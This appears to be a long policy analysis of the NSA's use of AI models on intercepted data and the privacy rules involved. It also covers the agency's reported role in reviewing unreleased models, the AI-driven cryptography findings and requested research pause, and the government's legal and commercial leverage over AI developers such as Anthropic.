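Named officials have mostly talked about using AI to handle data. David Imbordino, the agency's cybersecurity chief, said in September that the volume of data had always been a problem and that AI could get analysts to "the nuggets" faster, according to Defense One. The data includes signals from radar and weapons systems as well as intercepted communications. He was describing plans at least as much as current practice, and expected analysts to use AI in the near future to compare scattered pieces of information, which can now take days or weeks.

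Some of this work predates frontier models. In a freedom-of-information request, the American Civil Liberties Union, ACLU (2024), collected earlier public statements in which NSA officials described using AI to summarise raw intelligence, identify speakers, convert speech to text and detect threats to critical infrastructure. Frontier models add the ability to do many of these tasks at once and to follow instructions in ordinary language.

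### Why classified networks lag behind

To use a model on secret intercepts, the NSA has to run it on computers approved for classified data, which are often cut off from other networks. Those computers need large numbers of advanced AI chips. The spy agencies seem to have been short of these chips, since the White House approved $9 billion for them in May and the memorandum ordered a plan to give every security agency "adequate access" to computing power.

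Isolating networks from one another makes the chip shortage worse. Suppose three secret networks each need 100 chips at their busiest hour but only 30 on average, and their busy hours don't coincide. If they could share, they might need only 160 chips in total (100 for the busy one and 30 for each of the others), instead of 300 that mostly sit idle. The figures are invented, but any group of networks that security rules keep apart has this problem. Model exchanges would spare agencies from preparing the same model twice, but they wouldn't let one network use another's chips.

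A copy on an isolated network also goes out of date, because companies update their models often and somebody has to bring in, test and install each new version. An agency that tests every version thoroughly will usually be running an old one. The memorandum's adoption pillar favours quick updates, while its assurance pillar requires the government to know about and approve substantial changes.

*Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 November that the agency's classified network had suffered an outage. There were no immediate signs of a cyberattack, and the outage may have been linked to a series of software upgrades. Analysts who relied on a model on such a network would lose access to it during an outage.

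### The rules for Americans' communications

The NSA's targets are foreign, but foreigners talk to Americans, so the agency inevitably collects Americans' messages too. Two main sets of rules govern what it may do with those messages. Congress and the president wrote both before large language models were available to analyze them.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government target particular foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the procedures but does not choose the targets, who numbered nearly 350,000 in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continues under the court's earlier approvals. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that Warner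 and Representative Jim Himes were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, covers much of the agency's other collection overseas. It permits bulk collection, the gathering of a whole stream of data without a specific target. Just Security gives the example of the Bahamas, where the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call and kept the recordings for 30 days. No court supervises this collection. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that agencies must instead follow procedures approved by the attorney general for information about "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and most American companies and associations.

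Both sets of rules require agencies to limit how they keep, share and search for Americans' information. Just Security argues that language models weaken each of these protections.

Agencies generally delete information about Americans after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that keeping it serves an intelligence need. A model could write thousands of these justifications, and an official who signs that many can't consider each one carefully.

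When the NSA shares reports, it usually replaces an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name has to make a formal request, which leaves a record. A model given several reports might be able to identify the person from the details, without a request or an obvious record.

Under Section 702, restrictions apply when an analyst searches for an American's name, email address or other identifier. A model can search by meaning, so if an analyst asks it who is organising a protest, it might identify an American whose name nobody entered and whose messages never contain the word "protest".

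These arguments are about what models could do, and Just Security has no evidence that the NSA has used one in these ways. Any ruling by the surveillance court on the subject is secret. But a plan to use AI to triage far more data would raise the question about searching almost immediately.

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on AI models. Under it, an agency that buys a commercial model does not thereby "collect" the personal data the company used to train it. But an agency that trains the model further on its own protected data must apply its usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing. Feldman argues that applying those rules can't work, because training changes the numbers inside a model and doesn't store records that someone could later find and delete. He thinks cautious agencies will avoid training models themselves and depend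 on commercial ones that they can't inspect.

If he is right, the guidance conflicts with the adaptation pillar, which encourages customised models. The guidance may no longer be in force. The memorandum rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", but it isn't clear whether that includes this document, which a different office issued a month later.

Feldman probably makes the problem sound a little too easy to solve. He acknowledges that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, and proposes safeguards such as adding random noise during training and filtering a model's answers. But a filter that can catch a phone number would have more trouble with an answer that identifies someone without naming them. If a model the NSA had trained on intercepts went onto a shared exchange, staff at other agencies might learn things from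 it that the NSA's rules would not let them see.

An agency can also leave the model unchanged and connect it to a database from which it retrieves documents as it answers. Officials can then still delete records or restrict access to them, and an analyst can look up the documents behind an answer. This would avoid the problem Feldman describes, but it wouldn't solve the problem of searching by meaning. The government hasn't disclosed whether the NSA does this.

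Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against such surveillance, quotes a news report that the company was nevertheless willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The group objects that this material includes Americans' communications. Anthropic's two positions are legally compatible because the government doesn't regard the collection as domestic surveillance.

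### What a human check can catch

Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" compliance with surveillance law and the agency's internal rules. People can check some things well, such as whether a search had a valid purpose, whether a report hides an American's name, or whether an intercept cited in a summary exists and supports what the analyst wrote.

Checking what a model ignored is much harder than checking what it flagged. Suppose the NSA collects a million messages and 100 of them matter. A model flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 10,000 messages. Analysts then have roughly 10,100 messages to read instead of a million. At two minutes per message, checking the flagged messages once would take about 42 analysts a full working day, and checking them three times would take about 126.

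The 10 important messages that the model missed are among some 990,000 that nobody reads. If analysts read a random 10,000 of them, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. The agency could test the model more effectively by planting messages it already knows are important and counting how many the model flags. The memorandum's standard methods ought to include this kind of test of the whole system.

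Reviewers can also trust a model too much. Just Security cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, and warns that a model's confident, well-reasoned prose may encourage it. A reviewer who has just rejected 100 false alarms might instead dismiss a real one.

Intelligence standards require analysts to identify their sources and separate what they know from what they infer. A model may give different answers to the same question, and no one can reliably trace an answer to the training data behind it. Some conclusions also can't be checked when they are made. If a model labels someone a future threat and no attack follows, the label may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's plans.

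### The privacy objection

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected four days after the memorandum came out. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of claiming to support civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. Trump's memorandum has nothing comparable to the detailed framework that accompanied Biden's, which prohibited some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others that could seriously affect people, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

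EPIC is right about the text. The accountability pillar forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which agencies already had to avoid. It adds no test that an agency must pass before running a model on intercepted messages. The memorandum does order a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. That policy, which was due on 3 September, could restore some of what was lost.

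EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because noncitizens have constitutional rights and privacy protections too. The phrase probably changes little by itself, because the memorandum must be carried out "consistent with applicable law" and Executive Order 12333 still protects permanent residents. But officials could copy the narrower wording into the new policies, and staff could then base their checks on it.

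The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Congress should set the limits on domestic surveillance, so that they don't depend on the executive branch alone. Trump's replacement of Biden's framework is a good argument for that, since a later president could replace his just as easily. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the Privacy Act let people sue over some violations, as Feldman notes, but a person would first have to find out that a model had read their messages.

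## What has the NSA done with its role since August 2026?

Since August the NSA has influenced what leading developers do with unreleased AI. But the best-documented case involves research into code-breaking, not the classified hacking tests that the June executive order provides for. There is much less public evidence of those tests.

### Is the testing programme running?

The voluntary programme is probably operating, at least in part. In August DiMolfetta described the NSA as taking a key role in it, though Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part. The government's list of withheld emails shows that officials were clearing trusted partners for a covered model until 17 September. That month, a White House official still described the framework's implementation as unfinished. Officials may have been handling models case by case, as they did with Mythos in the spring, while they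 worked out a regular procedure.

None of this shows that the NSA has run a classified benchmark. Officials could approve or remove names on a customer list without testing any models. Britain's AISI has been far more open about its work, such as its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model. The NSA may have examined the same model, but AISI's report is not evidence that it did or didn't.

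Officials can also learn about an unreleased model without running it, because developers can report the results of their own tests. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described such a case in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies had "promptly" reported them to the government. The statement confirms that the government knew what some unreleased models could do, but the companies did the testing.

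### The report that officials rejected models

On 6 December VandeHei wrote in Axios that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and added that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

VandeHei doesn't attribute these claims to anyone, even anonymously. He says only that he spent the week in Washington and San Francisco and picked up some insight there. The article includes no response from the NSA, the White House or a developer. Readers can't tell how many people told him about the rejected models, or whether they worked for a company that resented a delay or an agency that was proud of it.

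He also doesn't name the models or their developers, give dates, or explain what officials objected to. He says the NSA scrutinises and slows models, but that "the administration" rejected them or pulled them back, so another part of the government may have made those decisions.

"Rejected" is especially hard to interpret, because under the June executive order a developer doesn't need permission to release a model. Officials might have asked a developer to hold a model back, refused to clear the developer's trusted partners, or decided that the model was unfit for government use, which would be an ordinary purchasing decision.

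"Pulled back" could refer to events that were already public. In the spring the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more companies, and in June the company suspended two other models worldwide after a directive from the Commerce Department, not the NSA. If VandeHei was counting these three models, which are arguably "several", he may have uncovered fewer secret interventions than his wording suggests.

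VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. That is too strong, since CAISI also tests unreleased models. He approves of what he describes, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

VandeHei's claim that the NSA is more involved than the public knew fits what other news organisations reported that week about cryptography. But he is so far the only source for the claim about rejected models, and the companies' joint statement of the day before doesn't mention any.

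### What developers told the government in private

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, websites, phones and armies depend on a small number of shared methods. A company can usually send out a fix for a flaw in its own software, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects everyone who uses it, and fixing it means replacing the method, which can take years.

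According to VandeHei, the NSA's concern about AI and encryption goes back to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The "many conversations" Kosiba referred to in August may have included these, but he did not mention this work on stage.

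Anthropic and OpenAI have now confirmed part of this account in a joint statement. They say the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not identify the affected methods or the models that found the weaknesses, and they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Google did not join the statement.

The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times report of 3 December, which cites people familiar with the matter. According to the Times, the agency made the request weeks before the report, and before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major encryption method. As of 4 December,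 neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

One possible motive, according to VandeHei, is that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security, and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Stopping the work leaves less to steal, but a company that stops also learns less about which encryption methods are weak, and defenders need to know that to decide what to replace first.

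### The public warning

The government went public on Wednesday 2 December, when the NSA issued a press release advising the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (reproduced in part in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These newer encryption methods are designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could solve some of the mathematical problems behind today's methods. The companies say the new standards are based on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses that their models found.

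The NSA gave two reasons for upgrading encryption quickly. AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Upgrading protects only future messages, so every month of delay adds to what an adversary may eventually read.

The agency also published guidance that, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some widely used to secure websites. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

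A second statement that day was less alarming. After consulting the companies, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly assessed that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The press release had called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. The joint statement's wording also leaves room for a threat that is immediate but not widespread, such as an attack that only a government with enormous computing power could carry out. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, a little more categorically, that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

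Eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, backed the upgrade on the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". The agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the most common older methods, was affected. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat.

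Many people confused the secret findings with some that Anthropic had published. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that on 30 November the company announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era, the kind the NSA was about to recommend. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to this research. By then the price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, had plunged, and a US official told Axios that people didn't need to hoard food.

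The security researcher Christopher Soghoian objected to how little the civilian side of government had explained. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards. Yet it published only one short statement, late on 3 December. The statement named no methods, and NIST didn't link to it from its home page. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful source of technical information. Soghoian's understanding was that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke.

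The NSA acted within its remit when it advised the owners of classified networks, because its director is the national manager for those networks. But banks and hospitals use many of the same encryption methods, and they had to infer what they could from advice written mainly for the military and its contractors.

### Did the companies stop work?

Accounts of the pause differ, partly because some describe a request and others describe what the companies did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story from 6 December based on two unnamed sources, makes the strongest claim. The table compares it with the others.

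| Account | What it reports about a pause |
|---|---|
| The Information, 30 November | OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography |
| The New York Times, 3 December | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to limit further work to a small team |
| Joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No mention of a pause; the companies had restricted access to the findings |
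| VandeHei, 6 December | The administration asked the companies to pause; it is unclear whether all of them did |
| Reuters, 6 December | All three companies paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November |

The joint statement does not contradict the reports of a pause. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but the present tense could describe either a general policy or ongoing work. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down.

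Anthropic's publication of 30 November is harder to reconcile with a pause that began in October. The company may have finished the research earlier, or the pause may have covered only attacks on widely used methods. The Times' detail about a small team suggests that most researchers may have stopped while a few continued under NSA oversight. Even an insider who thought the work had never fully stopped could honestly call that a pause.

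The three companies probably did halt much of this work, but the evidence is thin. Only one of Reuters' two sources gave the October date for Anthropic, and the same people may have spoken to more than one news organisation. Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement and declined to comment further.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to discussing the arrangement openly. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. He doesn't confirm in the remarks Reuters quotes that OpenAI had stopped anything.

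### Clearances and a first look

Reuters' sources said the NSA had asked for a pause and had also shared proposed rules with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.

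The companies had already accepted something like the second proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. It would be difficult to block only attackers, because cryptographers establish that a method is safe by trying to break it. Safeguards that block an attacker may also block a student or a bank's security team.

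The clearance rule would mainly affect foreigners. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and, according to Geo News, would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it would be classified. The government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government contracts but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

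A first look at a finding would give the NSA time to warn the owners of sensitive networks before it leaked. It would also let the NSA, the country's main code-breaking agency, use the finding against foreign communications for as long as people abroad kept using the weak method. If attacks do require enormous computing power, as VandeHei's account implies, intelligence agencies would be among the few organisations able to carry them out. The NSA would then have a reason to delay disclosure, though its public call for a faster upgrade suggests that, in this case at least, it put defence first.

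Reuters could not determine whether the government intends to make any of this a formal requirement, how widely requirements would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American encryption technology. If the clearance rule took effect, it would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

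Soghoian told Reuters that the plan was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the pause applied to one line of research while the companies' models kept improving in general, so it didn't use up two-thirds of the American lead. Even if Chinese developers are going to find the same weaknesses in a few months, those months could be valuable to people replacing their encryption, but only if they know they need to hurry. Until 2 December, almost nobody outside the government and the companies knew. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected replacing the encryption in their own systems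 to take several years, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

### Where the Super Intelligence Force fits

By December the most senior administration official speaking publicly about the episode was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had chosen him on 4 October to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the task force's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It was also to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

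The other members named in the story are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the NSA or the Commerce Department. Two weeks after the task force was created, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was focusing on how to use existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, which sounds more like legal work than model testing.

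In his other job, as director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden part in AI safety "almost certainly" influenced Trump's choice. That is a reasonable guess, but his only evidence is Clayton's oversight role.

Clayton's appointment partly revives an idea that was not adopted in the spring, when Sean Cairncross wanted to put an evaluation centre in Clayton's office. Clayton can coordinate policy around the hacking tests and presumably has some influence over the agency, but the decision on the threshold remains with the NSA director.

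On 5 December the White House circulated a statement from Clayton alongside the companies' own. Caputo and colleagues quote him as saying it was critical that developers act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He apparently meant the voluntary commitments that Trump and six companies had announced in September. He therefore based the government's expectations on a promise developers had made rather than on the executive order on testing.

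### How far this goes beyond the June order

The June executive order covers models, finished or in development, that hack well enough to pass the classified threshold. A model that finds weaknesses in common encryption might well qualify, but the order doesn't provide for limits on what a developer's own researchers may study.

The reported proposals apply to work on encryption, whatever model is used. A researcher who made a significant discovery about encryption with a fairly weak model would have to show it to the NSA first, but the proposals would not affect a very capable hacking model that nobody used on encryption. The sources do not define "significant".

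The order's confidentiality terms bind officials and protect the developer, whereas the cryptography proposals would let the government stop a developer's employees from seeing or sharing their own results.

The order's 30 days of government access would be far too short to deal with a weakness in encryption. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had started moving their systems only on the day of the public warning, they would have up to seven months to meet their target, and they are better equipped than most. The NSA may therefore have had good reason to want an arrangement that the order doesn't offer. Anthropic's reported pause has already lasted about twice as long as the order's access period, and no end date has been reported.

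Other directives fit parts of the episode better. The adoption memorandum's partnerships with developers are meant to prevent theft, the danger that reportedly worried intelligence officials. Executive Order 14412, issued in June, is meant to speed up the country's move to post-quantum encryption, and the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office cited it in their joint statement. But protecting a company's discoveries and replacing weak encryption are both different from deciding who may look for the weaknesses.

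## Can a developer refuse?

A developer can legally decline to show the government a model before release. Under section 3(c) of the June executive order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. But the government is a customer of the main developers and has other legal powers over them, so refusing could still harm a developer. No developer appears to have publicly refused a test, so outsiders can only estimate the harm by looking at disputes about other things.

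### What the no-licensing clause covers

The clause limits what officials can do with section 3. For example, they could not use it to forbid the release of any model that the NSA's director has not approved. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have done so anyway. A licensing scheme would need a basis in an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress, so the president gave up little by signing the clause.

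The clause applies only to "this section". Under section 5 of the White House's order, agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, and nobody can enforce the order in court. A developer that thought officials had forced it into a test could not sue them for breaching section 3(c). It would have to show that they had broken some other law.

Refusing also doesn't permanently keep a model away from the NSA. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that the government can assess any model, whether or not its developer volunteers, and that the order does not make the NSA director's determination depend on a developer's request. Once a model is on sale, the agency can buy access and test it. A refusal mainly delays the government and denies it the chance to examine the model on terms the developer has agreed to, such as with its safeguards off.

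### Government contracts

Tillipman argues that federal purchasing could make the framework compulsory without anyone issuing a licence. Congress could require agencies to buy only evaluated models, much as it required them to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. In that case, vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to keep a separate federal line. The White House could also change the rules for federal purchases without Congress.

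An individual agency could more quietly favor models that have been through the government's evaluation when it scores bids. If it scored bids out of 100 and gave those models five points, a developer that stayed out could still bid but would lose any contest closer than five points. The agency could later turn the preference into a condition of entry. Tillipman cites as a precedent FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, which began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and was eventually written into statute.

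This pressure can reach developers that sell nothing to the government. A contractor that builds a federal system on a commercial model has to certify that it meets the terms of its contract. A false certification can expose the contractor to a fraud claim, so it will want assurances from the model's developer.

The White House's adoption memorandum includes a harsher measure, which tells security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. An agency can end a contract "for convenience", in which case it normally pays for work already done, or "for default", which treats the supplier as having failed and can damage its later bids. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as urgent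 operations or testing, but must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

Breaking Defense reads this clause as aimed at companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, which is different from declining a test before release. The memorandum's policies mostly cover systems that agencies use, and one refusal is not a repeated pattern, so canceling a contract over it would require a strained reading of the text.

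### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supply-chain designation does more damage than a cancelled contract because it also restricts what other contractors can use. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the Pentagon can exclude a product from its systems, and from contractors' work on those systems, if it finds that the product poses a national security risk that the law covers.

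Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

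Five days later Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion about the risk.

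Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also objects that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There is no sign that it has decided yet.

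The damage can spread beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might find that easier than proving that none of its military work involves Claude. The technology industry association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

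Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the military could do with a model it had bought, not about a refusal to be tested. Anthropic had let the Commerce Department's testing office evaluate its models since 2024. Other developers could still see that a formal sanction came soon after Anthropic said no to the Pentagon, and that the NSA kept using Mythos with White House permission. A developer whose model the government badly wants has some bargaining power, which a company with an easily replaced model would lack.

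### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology. Giving a foreigner access inside the United States also counts as an export. A licence requirement can therefore amount to a ban for an AI company with customers and engineers from many countries.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. That Friday, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic took both models offline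 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

The official reason was national security. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the letter was apparently prompted by concern that people could get around the model's safeguards and by a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

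The export restriction, though aimed at foreigners, also disrupted the NSA's work. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June that they would lose access to Mythos, according to one of two unnamed people who spoke to DiMolfetta. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. A US official gave The Economist's defence editor a different explanation, that the NSA's red teams, which test the government's own networks, lost their authority to use Mythos because they had been using it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. None of these accounts suggests that anyone meant to cut off the NSA.

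About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce partly relented and let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models but did not explain what that involved. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps that would make it harder to abuse Fable 5's hacking ability. Anthropic could then restore access worldwide, but neither it nor the NSA seems to have announced when the agency's analysts got Mythos 5 back.

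The government had imposed a licence requirement on two AI models 10 days after the president signed an order disclaiming one. The requirement and the order are legally compatible because Lutnick relied on the export-control law, not on section 3. That distinction would have made little practical difference to a company with a worldwide business.

The order was not a penalty for refusing a test either, since the voluntary framework did not exist until August and officials objected to the risk of misuse. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, notes that the order raised questions about whether the Pentagon feud had played a part, but there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic's commitment on "releases" is more relevant, because the company made it about future models while the government was blocking its current ones. If the commitment includes early access for officials,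 Anthropic's cooperation is less voluntary than the framework's name suggests.

### Information that officials can withhold

Officials also control warnings and test results that developers would like to have. Under the adoption memorandum, the NSA and other agencies may share intelligence about threats with "willing" companies, and the executive order lets officials share their assessments of models "as appropriate". Officials don't need a legal finding to exclude a company. An excluded developer might learn too late that a foreign spy service was trying to steal its model, or might never see how its model did on the classified tests.

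Withholding threat warnings is probably the government's weakest lever. If a foreign government stole an American frontier model, the United States would suffer along with the developer, so officials have a strong reason to warn even an uncooperative company. The memorandum lists threat-intelligence sharing among the grounds for waiving its termination clause. The leading developers also have information to trade, such as their progress towards breaking encryption, which they began reporting to the government in the summer. Losing the warnings would hurt smaller developers more, because they are less able to watch for spies themselves.

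### Why a developer might agree anyway

Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic praised the order. Officials had not yet written the framework's terms. Tillipman thinks this was part of the attraction, since the companies taking part could help write them. Joining a voluntary scheme also gave the companies their best argument against a compulsory one.

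An NSA test could be useful in itself, because the agency may find a dangerous ability that the developer's own staff missed. The developer gets this help without hiring people with security clearances.

Taking part may also offer some protection from blame. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the developer could point out that the government had examined it first. This protection is more political than legal, because the order gives participants no immunity from lawsuits. Staying out could carry a legal risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard of care, the level of caution that people expect of a responsible company. A victim's lawyer might then ask why a developer had skipped a test that its competitors took.

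Refusing could also hurt a developer's sales. Most agencies can't judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to have bought the model that causes the next big breach. Tillipman expects buyers to value a government evaluation even if no tender requires one. She stresses that "covered" is a risk label and not a seal of approval, but a buyer looking for a strong cyber defence tool might be drawn to a model that the NSA considers dangerous.

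However, a developer that opts in has to let outsiders handle an unreleased product. Ropes & Gray advises companies to study the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms first. The firm adds that a non-American developer might get into trouble at home for submitting its model to an American spy agency.

### Is the scheme mandatory in effect?

Tillipman gives the fullest argument that the purchasing rules described above will make participation compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray is more cautious, saying only that the arrangement "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly feared the same thing in May. Both legal analyses are predictions made in June, before the framework was finished. No agency is publicly known to have made participation a condition of a contract.

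In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, which discusses the unsigned draft of the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) defend voluntary review. They accept that a developer that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. They think the danger from AI hacking outweighs those drawbacks. They argue that without a settled procedure, officials will still get access, but through back channels and on terms that vary by case. Within three weeks, the export controls confirmed their worry about improvised decisions, although Trump had signed the order by then.

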